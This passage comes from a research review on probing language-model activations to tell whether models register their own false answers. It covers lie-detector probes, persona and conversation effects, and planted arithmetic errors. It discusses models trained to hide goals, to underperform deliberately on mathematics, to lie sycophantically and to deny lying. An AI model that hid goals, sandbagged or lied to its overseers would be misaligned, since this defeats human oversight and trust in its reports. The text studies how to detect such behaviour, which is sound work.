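The last column comes from a much simpler method, in which the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "No" and "Yes". Across the eight models, this did about as well as the probe, with a median of 0.91 for each, and it did far better on the two models with assumptions about gender. For these lies, access to the activations added little information beyond the odds that the model would admit lying, and the probe may be measuring much the same thing as those odds.

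The probe's most instructive failure was on the model that underperforms at mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the researchers put an example of the behaviour into the previous turn. They suggest that without the example, the model did not necessarily believe that it had the hidden goal. If they are right, the probe scored the model's denials low because they were closer to sincere, and the example earlier in the conversation changed the model's belief.

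Their test with hints towards a different letter comes closer to snowballing, because the model answered under pressure from the preceding text. On one question about the Stone Age, Qwen3.5-397B always chose C without a hint, but it argued for D when told that the answer key marked D. The researchers then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key and prefilled "Yes" as its reply. The contrast score was −0.48, against −14.81 for a matching case in which the key marked C. All 197 honest cases scored lower than the false one. The false case's negative score doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on rank. For the Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, both the probe and the model's own yes/no probabilities were nearly perfect on this test.

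Other results for follow-up questions are weaker. Cooney and colleagues ask a version of "did you lie?", let the model answer, and apply a probe to the token where it says yes or no. They trained the probe on lies about which country a city is in, and "did you lie?" worked best of the phrasings they tried. The probe reached a median balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 on models instructed to lie. It reached only 0.65 on models trained to hide a goal, which include seven of the eight in the table. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of the question itself. Adding "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" made almost no difference when the probe's training data resembled the test data. On other datasets, it sometimes improved detection in Llama models, in one case a great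 deal, but made it slightly to moderately worse in Qwen models.

### What a later question can't establish

A closing phrase and a follow-up question both add text before the experimenter takes the reading. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that such a reading measures the state the question produced, not the state before it. He uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence that the choice or reason it describes already existed.

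He demonstrates the mistake with a guessing game. He told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose secretly from ten numbered options and to reply only "DONE". After that reply, each model's runs all contained the same text, so the model was in the same state in every run. When asked later what they had chosen, the models named different options in different runs. These differences arose when the software sampled the final answer, so no run can have contained a secret choice of its own before the question.

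Shkolnikov then wrote a choice into the conversation, for example "Your secret choice for this game is index 8". The models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on that choice, so they can evidently retain a choice that is in the text. When he had the software draw a choice at random and added it to the history, the models' later answers followed it in about 99% of cases. The models kept to this random choice much as they keep to a wrong product once the assistant has written it.

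In the multiplication example, unlike the guessing game, the text differs depending on whether the answer given is 190 or 180, so the model's activations can already differ before anyone asks a question. The objection shows only that a verdict read after the question could have arisen in two ways: the model may have registered the error while it was continuing, or it may have worked out 12 × 15 only when asked whether it had been truthful.

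This objection applies fully to the most flexible probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues. When they append a follow-up question, the probe reads only the tokens of that question and the reply, which did not exist when the model gave its answer. In a separate comparison, they appended no question and read the denial itself, and the median AUROC was 0.94 for the seven models they took from Cooney and colleagues. That reading comes from the moment of the lie. But the model's written reasoning, which stated the hidden goal, was still in the text, so the probe may have been detecting a contradiction between the denial and that reasoning.

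There is also direct evidence that asking about correctness changes what a probe finds, rather than only strengthening an existing signal. Poulis and colleagues compared statements standing alone with the same statements after "Is the following correct?". The truth directions under the two conditions had little in common, whereas directions found under differently worded questions were closely aligned. Probes trained on arithmetic without a question lost much of their accuracy when the question was present, at the layers where they had worked well without it. With the question, the separation between true and false arithmetic built up gradually and peaked only in the last layers.

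To answer the objection, an experimenter has to take the reading before anyone asks whether the claim is true. The earlier comparison between a conversation that says 190 and an otherwise identical one that says 180 does this, because the probe reads the token just before the doubled figure. Any text between the claim and the reading has to be the same in both conversations. The experimenter also has to train the probe on conversations with this structure, varying the amount of text after the claim, so that the training data covers the positions and distances used in the test. If the probe separates right from wrong products on multiplication problems that weren't in its training data, the information was present when the model continued.

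The examples should include some wrong products to which the model assigns high probability and some correct ones to which it assigns low probability. Otherwise, the probe may detect only how improbable a product is. Using many different multiplication problems also keeps the probe from relying on particular numbers, such as the 380 or 360 that the model is about to write.

The experimenter can then append the follow-up question to the same conversations. Later text can't alter activations that the model has already computed, so adding the question doesn't change the first reading. If both readings mark 190 as false, the model didn't need the question to produce the verdict. If only the second does, the question probably prompted the check, although a linear probe at a single token might also have missed a verdict represented elsewhere. Shkolnikov's objection allows for this kind of evidence,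 since he names activation readings and steering as ways to tell an internal representation from a later report. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information.

### More than one truth direction

A well-timed reading still requires a probe that detects the right kind of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

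The same probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions without further context and took its answers as its beliefs. They then added a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option and asked again, and the model again wrote its own answers. They counted a case as a lie if the model switched to the user's option, and paired it with a case in which the same biography came with a different option and the model kept its answer.

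Probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements then follow the instruction and true ones violate it, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts, which is well below chance and means it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. This suggests it had largely learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

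The failures don't mean that sycophantic lies have nothing in common with other falsehoods. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds together, it did well on every one. They conclude that a model has many truth directions, some that work everywhere, some that work for a single kind of truth and some in between. A probe trained on one kind finds a mixture of these. To predict how well such a probe will transfer to another kind, they compare its weights with those of a probe trained there:

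$$\cos_{\Sigma}(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

Here **w** with subscripts *A* and *B* are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Without Σ, this is the ordinary cosine between the two directions, which weights all 8,192 dimensions of the activations equally. The data vary along fewer than 100 of them, and Σ gives weight to those. The adjusted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

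Chat training seems to widen the gap. Probes for the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

A probe trained on statements about cities may not detect a snowballing error. A model that builds on its own earlier answer of 190 is going along with what the conversation has already accepted, which is more like going along with an expert user than processing an isolated false sentence. If the probe doesn't flag the error, that is only weak evidence that the model has missed it. Training the probe on many kinds of falsehood partly helps, but Ying and colleagues warn that it may still miss a new kind.

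Probes also do worse on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues graded their statements by the number of steps needed to check them. Probes did well on single facts and pairs of facts, but performance fell sharply when the model had to count how many of three or more listed cities lay in a given country, although this needed no new kind of knowledge. Arithmetic showed the same pattern. At layer 25, true and false equations with one operation formed separate groups, while those with two or three were increasingly mixed. Training on harder examples helped little, since a probe trained on equations with two operations reached only about 0.65 on those with three.

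The claim "12 × 15 = 190" takes one operation to check, and its result is wrong by no more than ten, like the errors Poulis and colleagues used, so a probe has a fair chance of detecting it. Checking "2 × 12 × 15 = 380" takes two operations, so the probe could flag the original error and miss the one that follows from it.

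## Whether the verdict survives once the conversation accepts the claim

After the assistant writes that 12 × 15 is 190, the user may accept the answer and build a price list on it, and both may treat it as correct for several turns. The model might still represent 190 internally as false while going along with it. Or that representation might change, so that by the time the user asks for double the product, a probe scores 190 like a correct answer.

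The activations over the original "190" don't change, but the model computes a new verdict when the claim comes up again, and the new verdict can differ from the first. If the verdict is still "false", a probe could detect the error late in the conversation, and the model would meet all four conditions for continuing an answer that it registers as false. If the verdict changes, the condition on activations fails, and the later errors look the same inside the model as any other mistake.

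### Conversations that reverse the mark

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in Gemma 3 27B, an open model Google released in 2025. They paired each yes/no question with both answers and recorded the activations on the word "Yes" or "No", so they could measure how the model represents even an answer it would never give. They then trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space.

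The first probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained failed an easy test. After a short "opposite day" prompt with two examples of reversed answers, it scored wrong answers to science questions above right ones, apparently because it had learned which answer the assistant was supposed to give. The researchers then trained a new probe on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the answers by the facts. This probe could succeed only by finding a signal that matches the facts even when the expected answers are reversed.

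To summarise how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones on a set of questions *Q*, they compute a margin:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q_i\in Q}\Big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\Big]$$

Here φ is the probe's score before σ turns it into a probability, *a* with a plus sign is the correct answer to a question, and *a* with a minus sign is the wrong one. Suppose the set contains two questions, whether 12 × 15 is 190 and whether it is 180. In a new conversation, the correct "No" to 190 might score 2 and the wrong "Yes" −1, a difference of 3. The correct "Yes" to 180 might score 1.5 and the wrong "No" −0.5, a difference of 2. The margin is the sum of these differences, 5. After a conversation that has accepted 190, "No" to 190 might score −1 and "Yes" 1, while "Yes" to 180 might score 0.5 and "No" 1. The differences are then −2 and −0.5, so the margin is −2.5. A negative margin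 means that, on balance, the probe scores the wrong answers above the right ones.

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One, from earlier published work, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. On questions about the conversation's topic, the margin started positive and became negative, while on general questions it stayed roughly the same. The consciousness result also held when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation live. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

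| Questions | Correct answers with no earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The model's answers moved along with the mark. By the end of the chakra conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong, though it had answered more than three quarters of them correctly in an empty one. So these conversations didn't open a gap between what the model registers and what it says. They removed the registration, at least as far as this probe can tell. (The consciousness questions make a shakier test, since marking "Do you experience qualia?" as a plain "No" takes a side in a live dispute. Lampinen and colleagues chose the chakra conversation partly because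 its correct answers are less ambiguous.)

False content in the context did not produce the reversal by itself. When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin barely moved. A story about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious shifted it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. The researchers also added one turn to the chakra conversation, in which the user revealed that it was an evaluation and the assistant criticised its own earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions then moved substantially back towards the correct answers, but did not become positive.

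The smaller Gemma 3 12B showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4B version changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of role play, in which the model's activations follow its current role, rather than of a lasting change in its knowledge. They also found that steering along a related direction could have opposite effects before and after a conversation.

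### Personas that mostly leave the mark in place

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also studied role play, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, and found that the model's internal mark of falsehood mostly persists. They had models play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of an era. For each of these 15 personas, they collected 120 false claims that the persona would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. As controls, they used false claims that the persona would have rejected, on the same topics. They mainly tested Llama 3.3 70B, from late 2024, and repeated the key tests on Qwen3-8B, from 2025.

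Their probe learned from the plain true and false statements of Marks and Tegmark. Since raw scores from different models aren't comparable, Sturgeon and colleagues put them on a common scale:

$$c=\frac{s-m_F}{m_T-m_F}$$

where *s* is the probe's score for a claim, and *m* with subscripts *F* and *T* is its average score for ordinary false and true statements. A typical falsehood therefore gets 0 and a typical truth gets 1. The lift is how far a claim rises on this scale after the researchers induce the persona. A lift of 0.05 covers a twentieth of the distance from false to true.

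The researchers compared several ways of changing a model. Persona fine-tuning trains the model on 300 questions answered in character. For character training, the researchers write a short constitution that sets out the persona's voice and worldview, and another model writes answers that follow it. The model being trained learns to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trains on descriptions of itself written in character. Emergent misalignment is an effect in which fine-tuning on narrow bad material, here harmful medical advice, makes a model express malicious views on unrelated subjects. It involves no historical persona.

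Sturgeon and colleagues tested commitment by prefilling a false claim as the model's own statement and replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They counted how often the model stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model used the claim in its reasoning.

| Change to Llama 3.3 70B | Probe lift for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Answers that reasoned from the claim |
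|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row mixes two sets of claims. The lift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, whereas the 56% covers 390 statements in 13 categories, some of them harmless controls. (The character-training figure needs care as well. The paper gives +0.124 once as the lift and once as the difference in lift between believed and rejected falsehoods, read at an earlier layer.)

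Persona fine-tuning is the clearest case of changing what a model says while barely changing its internal verdict. The fine-tuned model answered 98.4% of identity questions in character, yet the persona's false beliefs hardly rose on the truth scale, and the model usually dropped them when challenged. It often stayed in character while doing so, for example by still speaking as Darwin while giving up the aether. It defended the persona's true beliefs 64.9% of the time, so it was not simply giving way to any challenge. Prompting the model to play the persona, or showing it up to 32 biographical questions and answers, changed its behaviour even less and had little effect on its activations.

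It is less certain whether the model originally marked the aether as false. Persona fine-tuning raised the average score of the believed falsehoods by 0.05 to 0.43, so they must have started near 0.38. That is well below the 0.86 for the persona's true beliefs, but also far from the score of a typical falsehood. These claims sound plausible and appear in many old texts, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to likelihood or coherence. The scores do predict behaviour to some extent, since the model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

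The larger shifts came from training that changed the model's weights. After character training, Llama was 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths that its persona couldn't have accepted. The version with emergent misalignment gave malicious answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, but its probe scores moved further than those of any persona. The difference remained when Sturgeon and colleagues gave a character-trained model the same amount of training. Fine-tuning can therefore alter the mark itself. But a user who accepts 190 in conversation doesn't retrain the model, so the results from prompts and examples matter more for snowballing.

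Evidence for persistence also comes from text that relies on a false claim throughout. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put claims such as "New York City is the capital of Canada" inside a tag in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. They read the activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation from a middle layer into the words it makes more likely in the output, and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output.

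The unmodified model seldom adopted these claims as its own knowledge, so to get a comparable reading, Sutradhar and Roger ran it over answers in which a fine-tuned version had adopted them. Words related to falsehood came up far more strongly than when the prompt contained no fact. Qwen3-8B can therefore keep registering a claim as false while it processes an assistant's answer that takes the claim for granted, which is much like reading back a planted error and its consequences.

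The fine-tuned model had trained on a large collection of documents that each followed a tagged fact and took it for granted. When it wrote answers based on new false facts in the tag, words indicating falsehood almost disappeared from the lens's output, falling to the level for true facts. The lens came from the unmodified model and might have stopped working on the changed activations, but a control makes this less likely. In models fine-tuned to believe one particular falsehood, the same lens still picked up signs of falsehood for other false claims. However, the model trained on tagged facts gave up its claims under pressure more readily than the models trained on a single falsehood, so the absence of these words doesn't guarantee that a model is firmly committed to a claim.

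### Why the studies disagree

Lampinen and colleagues and Sturgeon and colleagues both had models take on a role, but almost everything about their measurements differs.

| | Gemma conversations | Historical personas |
|---|---|---|
| What leads the model towards the falsehood | Turns in which the assistant has already asserted related claims | A persona prompt, biographical examples or fine-tuning |
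| Where the tested claim sits | In the assistant's answer to a yes/no question | In a bare statement in the user's turn |
| Token read | "Yes" or "No" | Last token of the statement |
| Training data for the probe | Answers to general questions, with and without opposite day | Plain statements outside any conversation |
| Evidence of change | The margin changes sign | The claim rises towards the level of true statements |

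The result probably depends on which token the probe reads. At the word "Yes", the model has just processed an answer in the assistant's voice, and its activations probably contain information about whether that answer suits the assistant it is currently playing. Training on opposite day teaches the probe to ignore a blanket reversal of answers, but not to ignore the views of a particular character. At the end of a user's statement, the assistant hasn't yet responded. Asking a question may also have an effect, and Lampinen and colleagues say they can't rule out that it changes the role the model is playing.

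Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the speaker matters by scoring their claims again in the assistant's own turn, and the results did not change significantly. So the speaker can't explain much by itself. The different probes are not a complete explanation either, because each study also scored ordinary facts for reference. In the chakra conversation, the probe that ranked chakra answers the wrong way round still handled general questions correctly, so it hadn't just stopped working in a long text. The model could in principle still have kept the truth about chakras along a direction that the probe doesn't use.

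The most likely explanation is what the assistant has already said. In the Gemma experiments, the stories and conversations share the same model, kind of question, token and probe-training method, but the large reversals appear only where the assistant has spoken in favor of the false view over several turns. Sturgeon and colleagues' personas had no such history. Their prompts and examples described Darwin, but he had not argued for the aether in any earlier turn. A direct test would be to have the persona defend the aether at length and then score the same statement again.

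A snowballing error falls between these cases. The false statement is in the assistant's own turn, as in the chakra conversation, but it may be a single slip in an otherwise sober exchange where the model isn't playing a character. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) comes closer to this by studying wrong answers that models gave to trivia questions and then kept. Tran fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, froze it, and asked the model to answer again. On questions the probe hadn't trained on, the predicted chance of being correct rose by an average of 0.32 for answers that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both times, and by 0.20 for Llama-3-8B.

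At face value, a wrong answer looks more correct inside these two models merely because the conversation has kept it. The result did not hold in the other four models that Tran tested this way, and all six date from 2024. It also depends on the measure. When Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B whether its answer was true, the probability it gave to "true" barely changed for the wrong answers it had kept. A probe trained only on first answers may misread repeated ones, so the rise could come mostly from repetition rather than a changed verdict. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true.

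### Instructions to lie and contradicting documents

A model that obeys an instruction to answer wrongly is a simpler case than one that gradually adopts a false view, because the instruction itself implies that the answer is wrong. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave models a statement and asked for "True" or "False" under a truthful, neutral or deceptive instruction. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one.

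Long and colleagues compared the activations behind these answers using sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. The features were nearly the same under the truthful and neutral instructions but differed sharply under the deceptive one, most of all between layers 10 and 16 of Llama's 32, and a few switched on or off almost completely. Linear probes at the token before the answer could predict "True" or "False" under all three instructions. The researchers infer from this that the deceptive instruction leaves the facts intact and changes only which word the model selects later.

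The probes can't show whether the verdict survives, because Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the model's output. Suppose a model always lies, so it outputs "False" whenever a statement is true. A probe trained on these outputs will do equally well whether the activations still mark true statements as true or have flipped along with the answers, because in the first case it can learn the labels in reverse. One could distinguish the two cases by applying the probe trained under the truthful instruction to activations from the deceptive one, and checking its predictions against whether the statements are actually true.

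Lampinen and colleagues did something similar with opposite day, in which the model is openly told to answer wrongly. Their first probe reversed, but a second, trained both with and without that instruction, followed the facts in each case. So at least in Gemma, the truth seems to stay readable in one direction under such an instruction, while another direction follows the expected answer. Ying and colleagues' probe for a model playing a dishonest person also suggests this, since it largely learned literal truth with the labels reversed. The chakra conversation is more troubling for anyone who relies on probes, because even the direction that had followed the facts on opposite day reversed.

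Documents in the prompt can also contradict what a model has learned. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how such text changes the activations of four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told a model to support or refute a statement and recorded the activation just before it complied. Subtracting the activation for the false completion from the one for the true completion gave what they call the truth vector of that statement. They then compared the vector with a context passage in the prompt and without one:

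$$\theta=\arccos\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{v}_{c}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{nc}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_{c}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_{nc}\rVert}\right)$$

The subscript *c* marks the vector **v** with context, and *nc* marks the vector without it. An angle of 0° would mean that the context did not change the vector's direction, and 180° would mean that the context reversed it. The angle was nearly 90° in early layers and much smaller in the middle layers, then either levelled off or grew again towards the end. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. Context also tended to lengthen the vector, so the two completions were further apart.

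This angle doesn't establish that contradicting text turns the truth direction without reversing it. Swapping "true" and "false" for a statement flips both vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the result would be the same if every statement were mislabelled. The measure compares a model's activations for supporting or refuting a statement in two settings. It can't show whether the model later represents as true a claim that it first marked as false. Adarsh and colleagues also found no consistent link between the angle or length and changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False". Their results show that context changes these activations, especially when it conflicts with stored knowledge, and that a probe trained without context may not fit them.

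### How a mark of falsehood could lead to more falsehoods

An internal signal that an earlier answer is false may not help the model return to accurate answers, even if the signal lasts the whole conversation. If false statements tend to appear together in text, as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis of Ravfogel and colleagues holds, a model that represents one statement as false should assign a higher probability to further false statements.

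A small example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 90% of documents are reliable and 5% of their statements are false, while the other 10% are unreliable and 60% of theirs are false. A statement picked at random is then false with probability

$$0.9\times 0.05+0.1\times 0.6=0.105.$$

If the opening statement of a document is false, the chance that the document is unreliable rises from 10% to 0.06/0.105, or about 57%. The chance that its next statement is also false becomes

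$$0.57\times 0.6+0.43\times 0.05\approx 0.36.$$

After a true opening statement, the same calculation gives about a 7% chance of a false continuation. In this example, a model that can't tell whether the opening is false has to predict a false continuation about 10% of the time in either case. A model that can tell should predict one 36% of the time after a falsehood, more than three times as often.

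Real text may offer a weaker incentive. In the news articles that Ravfogel and colleagues examined, one event labelled "certainly false" made another only about twice as likely. The label also suits the hypothesis poorly, because annotators used it for events that the article presents as not having happened, as in "the company did not sign the contract". An article full of such events may be entirely accurate, so the figures show that denials cluster but only suggest that errors do.

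The experiments with small trained models are more convincing about the mechanism. Each training text contained two subjects, each paired with an attribute, such as a city with its country. In 99% of the texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model with one layer memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training steps. A truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 steps, around when the model began to lower the probability of a correct second attribute if the first was wrong. When every training text was true, this fully trained model developed no such direction. The same sequence appeared in small models trained on English sentences with paired truth values.

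In these artificial texts, a false attribute could be anything, so the best prediction after a falsehood spreads probability over many possibilities. In the running example, however, a model that only treats the earlier text as unreliable has no special reason to write 380 as the double of 12 × 15 rather than 350 or 400. To reach 380, it has to use the false answer of 190. The hypothesis therefore explains a general loss of reliability better than it explains answers that build consistently on a particular mistake.

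Ravfogel and colleagues also intervened in Llama-3-8B, the 2024 model in which false sentences had sharply lowered the probability of the next correct answer. When they shifted its activations at layer 11 from the false average towards the true one, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. This shows that activity along that direction can influence the answer, but not that it caused the original drop, because a push towards truth could help whatever caused the drop. All the sentences were about the language a person speaks, so the model may have picked up the narrower pattern that the languages in this text are wrong.

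These sentences appeared in plain text, not in a chat with an assistant. Developers train chat models to answer accurately and sometimes to correct themselves, which could weaken or break the link between an earlier falsehood and a later one. To test the hypothesis in a chat model, an experimenter could plant either the wrong product, 190, or the right one, 180, in otherwise identical conversations and then ask an unrelated question, such as what the capital of Australia is. If the model makes more errors after 190, and makes the most when a probe marks the product most clearly as false, the mark may be contributing to the errors. If only answers that use the product get worse, the model is relying on the number but has not become less accurate in general.

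By the end of the chakra conversation, the probe no longer classified the chakra claims as false, although Gemma's accuracy on general facts had fallen only from 99% to 95%. The conversation therefore can't serve as this test, because the hypothesis predicts further falsehoods only from a model that still registers the earlier ones as false.

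## Errors planted in earlier turns and the detection of snowballing

Arithmetic allows a cleaner test than a conversation about chakras because an experimenter can plant a wrong product by changing one number and leaving every other word the same, without having to argue for it over several turns.

Early work controlled the wording less tightly. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, gave three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models a question followed by either a correct or a wrong answer. They recorded the last layer's activation at the end of the question (**s**₁), after the wrong answer (**s**₂) and after the correct one (**s**₃), and calculated what they called an awareness score:

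$$\cos(\mathbf{s}_1,\mathbf{s}_2)-\cos(\mathbf{s}_1,\mathbf{s}_3)$$

The average score was positive in every model, which means that correct answers changed the direction of the activation more than wrong ones did. Duan and colleagues concluded that the models have some awareness of hallucination. But the correct and wrong answers also differed in wording. One question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The wrong answer, that watermelons grow in your stomach, mentions watermelons again, while the correct answer, "Nothing happens", doesn't. That difference alone might keep the activation after the wrong answer closer to where it started. The models also never had to continue from either answer. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and later experiments match the texts more closely and let the model continue.

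### Five kinds of planted error

Goel and colleagues had a program write 500 word problems from twelve templates, on subjects such as percentages, rates and geometry. Each problem takes two to four steps, and the assistant gives the result of each step in a separate turn. The program then made copies with an error planted in one step: the first step in 500 copies, the second in 250 and the third in 150. Fewer copies have later errors because only longer problems have a third or fourth step to continue with. With the 500 correct versions, there are 1,400 traces. If a trace already included assistant turns after the error, the program recalculated them from the wrong value, so a planted 190 would lead to a planted 380.

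The errors came in five types, assigned in rotation:

| Error type | What the program did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Off by one | Added 1 to the result | 12 × 15 = 181 |
| Wrong operator | Used another operation, such as addition | 12 × 15 = 27 |
| Wrong unit | Kept the number and changed the unit | 180 hours for 180 minutes |
| Magnitude | Multiplied the result by 10 | 12 × 15 = 1,800 |
| Wrong percentage base | Used 100 − *p* in place of *p* | 70% for 30% |

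They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3-4B, ran both with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, making five variants. They built pairs of contexts with the same question and the same request for the next step, but different results for the first step. They then trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two contexts apart, mostly from the activation at the last token before the model's reply. This is close to comparing a conversation that says 190 with one that says 180, just before the model gives the doubled figure.

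### Detecting the error and predicting its effect

Goel and colleagues scored the probe on two tasks. Detection is the usual AUROC for telling contexts with an error from contexts without one. Failure prediction looks only at contexts that contain an error and asks how often the probe gives a higher score *s* to a context *x* where the error ruins the final answer than to one where it doesn't:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{fail}}=\Pr\big[s(x_{\text{degraded}})>s(x_{\text{recovered}})\big]$$

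A context counts as degraded if the model's final answer is wrong after the planted error but right in the matching clean context. Suppose two conversations both contain wrong products, and the model recovers in one but builds on the error in the other. A probe that gives both a score of 0.97 has detected both errors, but its scores don't show which one will lead to a wrong final answer.

| Model | Detecting the error | Predicting a wrong final answer | Detecting the error from the best output measure |
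|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The last column covers six simple measures of uncertainty in the model's output, such as how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. None performed nearly as well as the probe. Before the experiment, Goel and colleagues had predicted that errors would do more harm where the probe's score stayed high over several steps than where it merely peaked. Neither the peak nor the persistence of the score distinguished the harmful errors from the others.

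The chance-level results for failure are less conclusive than they look, partly because of how the probe was trained. Training pushed every context with an error towards the same high score, whatever the model did next. A probe trained on the outcomes might find a difference that this one was not trained to detect.

The paper's definition of a failure adds to the difficulty, because a problem that a model gets wrong with or without the planted error counts as a non-failure, along with problems where it overcame the error. The models got only 23% to 31% of the final answers right from clean contexts, so most of the non-failures must be problems that the model couldn't finish anyway.

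There were also few failures to predict. The reported accuracies fit a test set of 86 problems (29.1% is 25 of 86, and 27.9% is 24). If that is right, no model can have had more than about 27 failures, since a failure requires a correct answer from the clean context. With 27 failures, a useless probe would score between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of such tests, and a mildly useful one could easily score 0.5. The true number of failures may be much smaller. The loss of accuracy from planted errors is given in the text as 4 to 8 percentage points, but the accuracy of Qwen3-4B without thinking fell only from 29.1% to 27.9%, a net loss of one problem.

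### What the models wrote

The models' replies showed none of this. The four variants without thinking never hedged in 258 replies each, and the thinking variant hedged in 1.9% of its replies. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence rating in one condition, the ratings fell at the two ends of the scale, and answers rated at the top were wrong about as often as those rated at the bottom.

The lack of hedging is weaker evidence than the useless ratings, because Qwen3-4B's replies after a planted error averaged only 18 tokens, which leaves little room for a caveat. Models also often fail to correct an error in their own turn, although they correct the same kind of error when it comes from outside (*Self-Correction Bench*, 2025). In that study, adding "Wait" after the error led models to make many of the missing corrections.

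Qwen3-4B's detection score hardly changed with thinking switched on, but its accuracy after a planted error fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. Goel and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs. But accuracy on clean problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%, so something about this setup hurt performance even without a planted error. The replies averaged only 89.5 tokens, which is very short for a mode built for long reasoning. If a length cap cut many of them off before the answer, that could explain much of the drop.

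Other results with the same family of models suggest the opposite. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises experiments in which Sinha and colleagues had Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters look up numbers and keep a running sum. Errors in the history caused further errors at every size, and thinking mode removed the effect. The original paper, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), found no such benefit when Gemma 3 models wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It also explains why the question is hard to settle by planting errors. If the planted reasoning is sound but its conclusion is wrong, the model may learn from the contradiction to distrust its own reasoning, and the experiment then measures how the model handles contradictions.

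### Whether the probe detects falsehood

Goel and colleagues describe the models as knowing about the error without saying so. Their best evidence is that the probe detects types of error it was not trained on. When trained on four error types and tested on the fifth, it scored above 0.91 in every model. It detected wrong units and errors of magnitude perfectly, and even on off-by-one errors, such as 181 instead of 180, it scored between 0.916 and 0.992. Holding out entire problems from training changed the detection scores by no more than 0.003, so the probe had not just memorised particular problems.

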